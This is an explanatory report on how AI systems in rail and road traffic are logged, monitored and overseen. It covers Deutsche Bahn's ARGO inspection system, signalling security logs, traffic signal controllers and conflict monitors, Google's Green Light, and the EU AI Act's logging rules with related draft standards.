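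ARGO's "hazard log" is a register of what could go wrong, which EU rules on railway risk require, rather than a time-ordered record of what the robot did. The engineers sorted the AI hazards into 12 groups, including image quality, labelling, testing and monitoring. For each group, they drew a tree with a safety goal at the top, narrower claims below it, and measures at the ends of the branches. The supplier must demonstrate every measure before the railway can use the system. Deutsche Bahn has not published the full trees, so outsiders cannot check whether the measures would be enough.

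The EU rules allow a railway to accept a risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. For ordinary software, Deutsche Bahn chose the railway standard EN 50716 and an independent assessor. For the learned part, it found no sufficient code of practice and no comparable system that had proved reliable enough to replace inspectors, so it had to estimate the risk directly.

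The main evidence would come from a shadow experiment, in which ARGO and human inspectors check the same trains for a set period. The new method has to be at least as safe as the old one, but nobody knows exactly how many defects human inspectors miss. It is also unclear whether ARGO may make up for a defect it misses by finding another that the inspector missed. For example, ARGO and an inspector might each miss two of 20 defects, but ARGO's result would be worse if it missed two cracked brake parts and the inspector missed two scratched panels. Walter and Hegemann mention a possible rule that only functions with the same safety rating could offset each other, but leave the question to future research.

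The experiment can also prove less because defects are rare. If ARGO found all of 20 real defects, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Engineers can add cases by damaging parts on purpose or generating images by computer. Walter and Hegemann want different techniques for training images and test images, because a model could otherwise pass by recognising traces of the technique rather than the defects. Qualified maintenance staff would label the images, with "uncertain" as an option, and a statistical check would measure how often the labellers agree.

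Ten test conditions, such as lighting and dirt, with four settings each make more than a million combinations, but a test set that includes every pair of settings at least once needs only a few dozen. Case studies have found that one condition or a pair causes many failures. The cited studies examined conventional software, however, so it is less certain that testing pairs is enough for a neural network.

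The system still needs an operating log. If a cover fell off at 250 km/h two days after an inspection, investigators would need the images of that cover, its score, the alarm threshold, the model version and the name of whoever cleared the train. From the hazard log, they could learn only whether the engineers had foreseen such a failure.

### Who changed the signalling?

Investigators may also need to know whether someone altered the equipment. Gamelas, Lovric and colleagues (2024) wrote *Security Logging and SIEM Guideline* for the ERTMS Users Group and EULYNX, two European railway bodies that work on common signalling standards. It gives railways non-binding advice on collecting security logs in a central system that can raise alarms.

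Older safety equipment is the hardest to log. Routers and firewalls produce usable logs, but interlockings, which stop signallers from setting conflicting routes, usually don't. Changing an interlocking could require a new safety approval, so Gamelas and colleagues recommend copying the messages on its network instead, if necessary through a device that lets data flow only outwards. This works only if the messages are unencrypted. They also advise keeping logs for the most critical systems on local collectors for 3 to 12 months.

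The *Secure Component Specification* (2026) from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, lists events that newer equipment should log, including access, changes to settings, administrators' actions, backups, attacks, failures and shutdowns. Users who retrieve a log get read-only access. The central security services must be able to require two people for high-risk operations, such as making someone an administrator or updating software.

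Under Europe's Rail's *Shared Cybersecurity Services Specification* (2026), each entry from purpose-built software has fields for the user, the type of login, the action, the object affected, the source, the result and the reason. It also carries a severity level:

| Event | Severity |
|---|---|
| An engineer logs in successfully | Information |
| A login fails | Warning |
| Repeated failures lock the account | Error |
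| Someone successfully changes an account's privileges | Information |
| Someone changes the security configuration | Alert |

The fourth row shows a weakness, because an intruder who gains extra privileges by a route the system accepts leaves an entry at the same severity level as a routine login. The specification allows relays to filter messages before they reach the central system, so a railway that forwarded only warnings and above would lose that entry. Relays should therefore forward all records of privilege changes.

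A component must be able to hold at least eight hours of unsent log entries, but the specification assumes that they remain accessible only until a restart. If a collision cut the power, the last entries could be lost unless a log server on the train had already stored them in permanent memory.

An AI tool on this network would probably appear in the user field as a program name and a process number. The number normally changes whenever the program restarts and doesn't identify the model. A railway could fix this by giving each AI system its own account and adding the model version to its log entries.

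### What does a traffic signal controller record?

Many American signal controllers already keep a detailed log using shared event codes, which Indiana's transport department, Purdue University and three manufacturers published (Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues, 2012). Each entry has a time to the nearest tenth of a second, a code and a number, and might mean "Detector 5 on" or "Phase 8 green", where a phase is a set of movements that get a green light together. According to a presentation from AASHTO (2014), the association of US state transport departments, the aim was for every vendor's controller to record "Phase 2 Green" in the same way. *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Li, Hainen and colleagues, 2020) made minor changes to three codes, so an archive should also note which edition applied.

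The codes cover the reason a green light ended, for example because no more cars were arriving or because the phase had reached its maximum length. A conventional controller can record a reason because it follows a rule. Some adaptive controllers, which adjust timings to the traffic, also use formulas that an engineer can work through. A learned controller has no such rule to cite, so the log needs more:

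| Record | Conventional controller | What an adaptive or learned controller should add |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Detectors switching on and off | Estimated queues, camera or phone data, and any sensor it ignored as faulty |
| Timings | Start and end of each green | The plan it chose, the delay it predicted and the model version |
| Overrides | Priority for a train or fire engine | The operator who changed or blocked a plan, and why |
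| Fallback | A switch to flashing lights | When and why it returned to a fixed plan, and who turned the AI back on |

The predicted delay is worth its few bytes, because an engineer can compare it with the real one to detect drift.

### What can an independent monitor prevent?

A separate monitor in the signal cabinet checks the lights. GRIDSMART's *MMU 516L-E Manual* describes one that looks for conflicting signals, a wrong sequence, incorrect timing and improper voltages. If the monitor finds two conflicting greens, it overrides the controller within about half a second and sets the lights flashing. According to federal guidance cited by the supplier Traffic Control Corporation, the lights usually flash red until a technician resets the monitor.

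The monitor reacts the same way to a fault caused by a loose wire, a programmer's mistake or a learned controller, as long as the AI has no permission to change the monitor's settings.

Sources differ on the safe state for traffic signals after a malfunction. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department, calls for flashing red on all sides, so every driver has to stop. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, part of a reference design for traffic systems, has all sides flash yellow, which only requires drivers to be careful. Red is the safer choice at a junction where drivers cannot see each other. The Iteris design also compares the lights actually showing with the signal state that roadside equipment broadcasts to vehicles, a check that suits automated cars.

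A conflict monitor does not check whether signal timings are sensible. For example, a controller that gave a side road six seconds of green every two minutes would cause long queues, even if it never showed two conflicting greens.

### Human authority, data flow and access

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. "Operational technology" means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and the guidance lists automated traffic flow as one example.

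CISA and its partners say that humans remain responsible for safety. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to a person. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

They prefer that the control network push data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing connection into the network. An attacker who took over the AI would then have no open route to the signals.

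The AI should have an identity in the logs that cannot be confused with that of a person or an ordinary machine. The maintenance system in the guidance's example has read-only access and logs every input and output with a timestamp. The same arrangement would suit ARGO.

The advice on human control is hard to apply to adaptive signals. A city with 300 junctions and 90-second cycles makes 12,000 timing decisions an hour, too many for anyone to review individually. People can instead set limits in advance, such as the shortest green for each road, and approve any change to them. CISA and its partners allow for this when they suggest safety thresholds and points at which a person steps in. The logs should then record the limits in force as well as the timings.

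### An AI that may recommend but not apply

Google's Green Light keeps a person in the loop by suggesting changes to signal timing plans rather than controlling individual cycles. It estimates the existing signal sequence from phone movements, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, and typically suggests moving a few seconds from one phase to another. Popular Science reports that city planners accept or reject each suggestion on a dashboard, but have to make any change in their existing control system. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, this can take as little as five minutes.

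Cities sometimes reject the advice or undo a change, which suggests that their review is genuine. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that Manchester's engineers often ignored suggestions, in many cases because they had set the signals to favour buses, and that Seattle reversed one change that brought no net benefit.

In an invented example, a junction has a 90-second cycle, and its side road gets 30 seconds of green, during which pedestrians cross the main road. The AI proposes cutting the green to 24 seconds. The engineer calculates that pedestrians need 26 seconds, seven for the walk signal and 19 to cross 20 metres at a slow pace, and enters 26 instead.

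| Time | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | AI service, model 3.2 | Proposes 24 seconds; predicts fewer stops on the main road |
| Monday 10:05 | Engineer's own account | Rejects 24 seconds as too short for pedestrians; enters 26 |
| Tuesday 07:00 | Controller | Starts the new plan |
| Tuesday 07:54 | Controller | Detector near the level crossing stays on |
| Tuesday 07:56 | Engineer's own account | Restores 30 seconds |

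The engineer had missed a second problem. If one car leaves every two seconds of green, the side road could clear 600 cars an hour before the change and 520 after it. With 550 arriving, the queue grows by 30 cars an hour, or about 210 metres, which is enough to reach the level crossing 200 metres back. The new timing broke no rule at the junction, because pedestrians had enough time and no two greens conflicted. Only the detector and a person could prevent it from leaving a car stopped on the railway.

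As with advice to an air traffic controller, the log has to record the AI's proposal separately from the person's decision. Otherwise, an investigator might blame the AI for a number it never suggested. The AI service had permission to write to a list of suggestions but had no account on the signal controller, so an attacker who took over the service could have proposed a dangerous timing but not applied it.

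Recommend-only control works for plans that last for months, but it is too slow for traffic that changes by the minute, such as after a football match. A city that wants an AI to respond that quickly has to let it act, within limits that engineers set and the controller enforces.

### How much is known about failures?

There is little public evidence about failures of learned systems in rail and traffic signals. Walter and Hegemann set out the tests that ARGO must pass but report no detection rates. Google Research measures how many stops Green Light prevents and how it affects emissions, but these figures don't measure crashes.

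This does not mean that failures are rare. An investigator could attribute a missed crack to poor maintenance, or a queue on a level crossing to bad signal timing, without asking whether a model had cleared the part or proposed the timing plan. Railways and cities could start to find out how common they are by adding two fields to their accident and fault reports, one for whether a learned component was in use and one for its version.

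## What do general AI laws and standards require of transport?

The European Union's AI Act, the main AI law that applies across sectors, requires AI systems that it classes as "high-risk" to keep automatic logs. But it exempts nearly all AI in vehicles, aircraft and trains from this requirement, which applies in full only to some of the AI that manages road traffic.

### Five duties on high-risk systems

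The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), puts duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a city buys a learned controller for its traffic signals, the supplier is the provider and the city is the deployer.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
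| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to a national authority |

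Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but mostly does not specify their contents. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs to record events that help identify risks and major modifications, and that let the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and these include the people who verified a match. It has no such list for learned traffic signals, so it does not expressly require their logs to name an operator who overrode a signal plan.

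Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the six-month minimum for keeping logs, which applies unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Six months should be enough when police investigate a collision at once, but not when engineers notice a pattern of crashes at a junction after a year.

Under Article 73, a provider has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The duty applies only if there is at least a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused the harm, so a signal supplier with poor logs might never find the causal link that would oblige it to report. By contrast, the US crash-reporting order requires a company to report a qualifying crash whether or not automation caused it.

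Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule would help investigators in any mode of transport. In the hypothetical taxi collision, it would have protected the only copy of the perception model, but the Act does not apply it to approved cars.

### Which transport systems do the duties cover?

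An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party approval under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act. Cars need such approval, so driving software would normally be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this rule even to AI supplied as a software update or a remote service.

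But the laws on motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail are in Section B of Annex I. For Section B products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, leaves only the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and some closing provisions, so none of the five duties in the table applies directly. An automated car can therefore be "high-risk" in law without being subject to the logging requirement in Article 12.

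Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new rules for these sectors. These include the requirements on logging and human oversight, but not the articles on retention, deployers or incident reporting. This obligation has applied since 27 July 2026, but there is no deadline for writing any rules.

Road and track tests are a partial exception. A country may now let companies test Section B products in real conditions, but its framework must include the Act's rules for such tests, including the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. A company testing a prototype car could therefore have to report serious incidents under the Act until the car is approved and on sale. After that, reporting would depend on vehicle law, such as the UN monitoring rules that are not yet in force.

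A system can also become high-risk through its use. Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the management of road traffic, but not of rail or air traffic. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, supplies the last three rows of this table:

| AI system | How the Act treats it | Does Article 12 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software in a car | High-risk, but left to vehicle law | No |
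| Obstacle detector that can brake a train | High-risk, but left to rail law | No |
| Tool that advises an air traffic controller | Left to aviation law | No |
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | High-risk | Yes |
| Live translation between a control centre and drivers | High-risk | Yes |
| Traffic-flow analysis that changes nothing by itself | Not high-risk | No |

Based on these examples, the Act would require an automatic log for a translation tool used by bus drivers, but not for the software driving an automated bus. A tool that only suggests signal timings, such as Google's Green Light, probably belongs in the last row, so the Act would not require a log of its suggestions.

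Suppliers may dispute the place of adaptive signals in the table. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that serves only non-safety aspects of efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The conflict monitor in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting greens, so a supplier could argue that a failure of the AI would not be dangerous. But the monitor does not prevent a badly timed green from leaving a queue of vehicles on a level crossing.

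The Commission's drafts also treat maintenance differently for products and infrastructure. The guidelines on products count detecting worn parts as a safety function if their failure could hurt someone. The infrastructure examples leave predictive maintenance out of the high-risk class because it is only one precaution among several. The difference may come from the word "directly" in the Act's test for infrastructure. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* defines a safety component of infrastructure as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property.

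### New dates after the 2026 amendments

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act were due to apply to road-traffic systems from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027 for all systems listed in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The supporting standards were late, and so was the designation of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

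Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is outside Chapter III of the Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay applies only to that chapter. Incident reporting has therefore formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is doubtful whether incidents involving any traffic system must be reported before December 2027.

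A supplier that sells even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without Article 12 logs until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities, which should include most traffic signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A city could therefore buy a signal controller in early 2028, of a model first sold in November 2027, and run it without the required logs for more than two years. The amendments don't settle whether retraining the software on new data counts as a significant change to its design.

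### How ISO/IEC 24970 would log an event

Two unfinished standards would supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. Its public draft is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which national standards bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* now lists the standard as a final draft, the last stage before publication, so details may have changed since the public draft.

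In the draft, a log is made up of entries that can each have five parts: a time, a source, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. In the invented taxi collision, the entry for the remote assistant's answer might give 21:14:26 as the time, the assistant's account as the source, "human input" as the event type, the word "yes" and the on-screen question as the data, and "information" as the severity. That entry alone would provide several facts that the car's own recorder could not.

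Providers use risk to decide which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones it should record. Engineers who overlook a hazard will probably not log it either. For example, if they don't consider the level crossing near a junction, they won't set the signal controller to record how far the traffic queue has reached. ISO/IEC's draft acknowledges a similar problem, that developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running.

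The triggers fall into three groups:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs from outside the intended domain, and drift in the model.
- **Human oversight:** interventions by users or operators.

The list includes no physical events, such as collisions or hard braking. A carmaker following the risk process would surely add collisions, but it would set its own threshold.

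*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the rest of the draft. Logs must hold error codes and messages, their severity, and what the system did next, such as retrying, switching to a fallback or alerting someone. Companies need long-term storage only for what the law requires, and it must be durable and backed up. Officially adopted rules determine who can read, write or delete entries. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed.

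These conditions are easier for a business partner to meet than for an injured cyclist. The scheme may be the company's own, and a lawyer who must preserve evidence for an appeal can't promise to delete it early. Like the UN recorder rules, the draft leaves others to decide who has the right to read the records.

### What the European draft adds

The *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), from the European standards body CEN, is designed to match Article 12. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for much of the method, so a provider would need both. The framework reached the enquiry stage, in which national bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026. According to catalogue entries, both standards should be published in Europe around June 2027, about six months before the duties for road traffic begin. Even after publication, following a standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance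 only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal.

CEN defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. ISO/IEC's draft does not define the word. Including missing changes matters because some of the worst failures happen when an expected action does not occur. On the Cambrian line in Wales, a signalling computer stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains, and each missing limit would count as an event under CEN's definition. However, a system can record a missing event only if it has an independent way to determine that the event was due.

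Under the European draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must also keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Unlike the Act's six-month minimum, this would solve the problem of the junction where a pattern of crashes emerges slowly.

### An AI log beside a vehicle recorder

The UN recorder stores a great deal about the car's movement and little about the model behind it. The general standards have the opposite emphasis:

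| Record | UN recorder, 2026 rules | ISO/IEC 24970 draft | prEN 18229-1 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and braking | Yes, around a triggering event | No set field | Changes in sensor values count as events, with no set field |
| Camera images | From 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after | Optional content | No set field |
| Detected objects | Yes, around a triggering event | Optional content, as an output | No set field |
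| Drift and unfamiliar inputs | Only an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) | Named triggers | Changes in accuracy count as events |
| Steps after an error | Faults and fallback | Retries, fallback, alerts and recovery | Relies on ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Person who intervened | Not named | User ID, where privacy permits | Relies on ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Exact model version | No set field for each learned component | Component identifier | Logs must help to show that the approved version was running |

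Neither approach would produce a complete record alone. A company could follow ISO/IEC 24970 and have no speed trace, because the draft lets the provider decide what data goes in an entry. A UN recorder could record a failure to detect a cyclist in full detail without identifying which build of the perception model was running. CEN comes closest to covering the version, since it defines traceability as being able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market. But requiring a field for the exact build would be safer than expecting each provider to infer the need for one from that definition.

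### UGAF-ITS: one set of evidence for three frameworks

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) combines three general AI frameworks for use in road transport, to reduce paperwork. It takes 37 obligations from the AI Act, 55 from ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for how organisations manage AI) and 62 from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and merges these 154 obligations into 12 controls, supported by 20 documents or records.

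Two obligations merge into one control if they require the same action on the same thing, such as keeping a risk register. If one is stricter, the control follows that one. For example, a six-month log would also satisfy a three-month requirement. If neither covers the other, the control includes both, as happened with human oversight.

Each control is placed in the vehicle, at the roadside or in the cloud, depending on where someone can enforce it and observe the evidence. The parties keep their own raw logs and exchange signed incident summaries, hashes, settings and records of who was alerted. This is sensible for companies that will not share everything, though no one can recover a lost log from its hash.

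Butt and colleagues tested the framework by running their own software on four invented deployments. With all three locations in use, a company would need 20 documents instead of 37, a cut of 45.9%, and 16 of the 20 would serve all three frameworks. The software contains the same catalogue of controls that it tests, so these results mainly show that the catalogue is consistent. The figure of 37 is also the researchers' estimate of what a company would write if it handled each framework separately. A company that already shares a risk register between frameworks would save less. No auditor or transport operator has tried the system, and Butt and colleagues state that their results do not establish readiness for real compliance.

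The framework's legal basis also needs revision. The framework assumes that the Act's duties began in August 2026, although a footnote mentions the proposed delay. It also places vehicle safety components under Annex III, which covers road traffic management. A carmaker using the framework would collect evidence for 37 obligations that the Act does not directly impose on its cars.

### One standard for every sector, or separate transport rules?

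Connected junctions are a good argument for a common logging standard. Butt and colleagues imagine a junction where the AI fails to detect a pedestrian. The carmaker blames the roadside data, the roadside supplier blames a model update from the cloud, and the cloud operator blames the roadside settings. If all three used the same log format, an investigator could combine their records into a single sequence. Vehicle rules alone can't require this, because they don't apply to the roadside supplier. A common standard would also record drift and unfamiliar inputs, which collision-based rules tend to miss, and would cover tools that no transport regulator has yet considered.

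The case for separate transport rules depends on their specific figures. Under ISO/IEC's draft, timestamps must be as precise as is "appropriate", which the provider must justify. Two carmakers could both comply even if one recorded speed ten times a second and the other once, and nobody could properly compare their crashes. Transport rules are more exact. For example, a car must record 14 seconds of images, and an aircraft's memory unit must survive an hour at 1,100°C. Transport also has approval authorities and, in aviation and rail, independent investigators who know how to use the data. A second set of duties would add costs for carmakers that already complain of having to prove the same thing twice.

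Sectoral law can regulate AI without weakening the duties. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into Section B as well, but they require the Commission to write the Act's logging, retention, monitoring and incident-reporting rules into machinery law by 2 August 2028. They set no such deadline for vehicles, aircraft and trains. For these, the Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account", which leaves it free to conclude that existing rules are enough. If transport had the same deadline as machinery, there would be much less reason to apply the Act to it directly.

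The most workable arrangement is probably for a general standard to define the parts of a log entry that every investigator needs, including the time, the source, the exact model version, and the person or program that acted. Transport rules would then set the triggers, sampling rates, crash protection and rights of access. The amended Act allows for this because the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the Act and the Annex I product laws together.

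Differences in terminology could still cause confusion. ISO/IEC's draft describes a change of control as a person or outside system taking or releasing "control points", such as the steering or the brakes. That would describe a gradual handover better than a single on/off flag. But the draft calls the release a "disengagement of control", so a driver who hands over to the automation disengages, while US road regulators would call the automation "engaged" from that moment. If a joint standard used the draft's term unchanged, cars would log a disengagement each time the automation came on.
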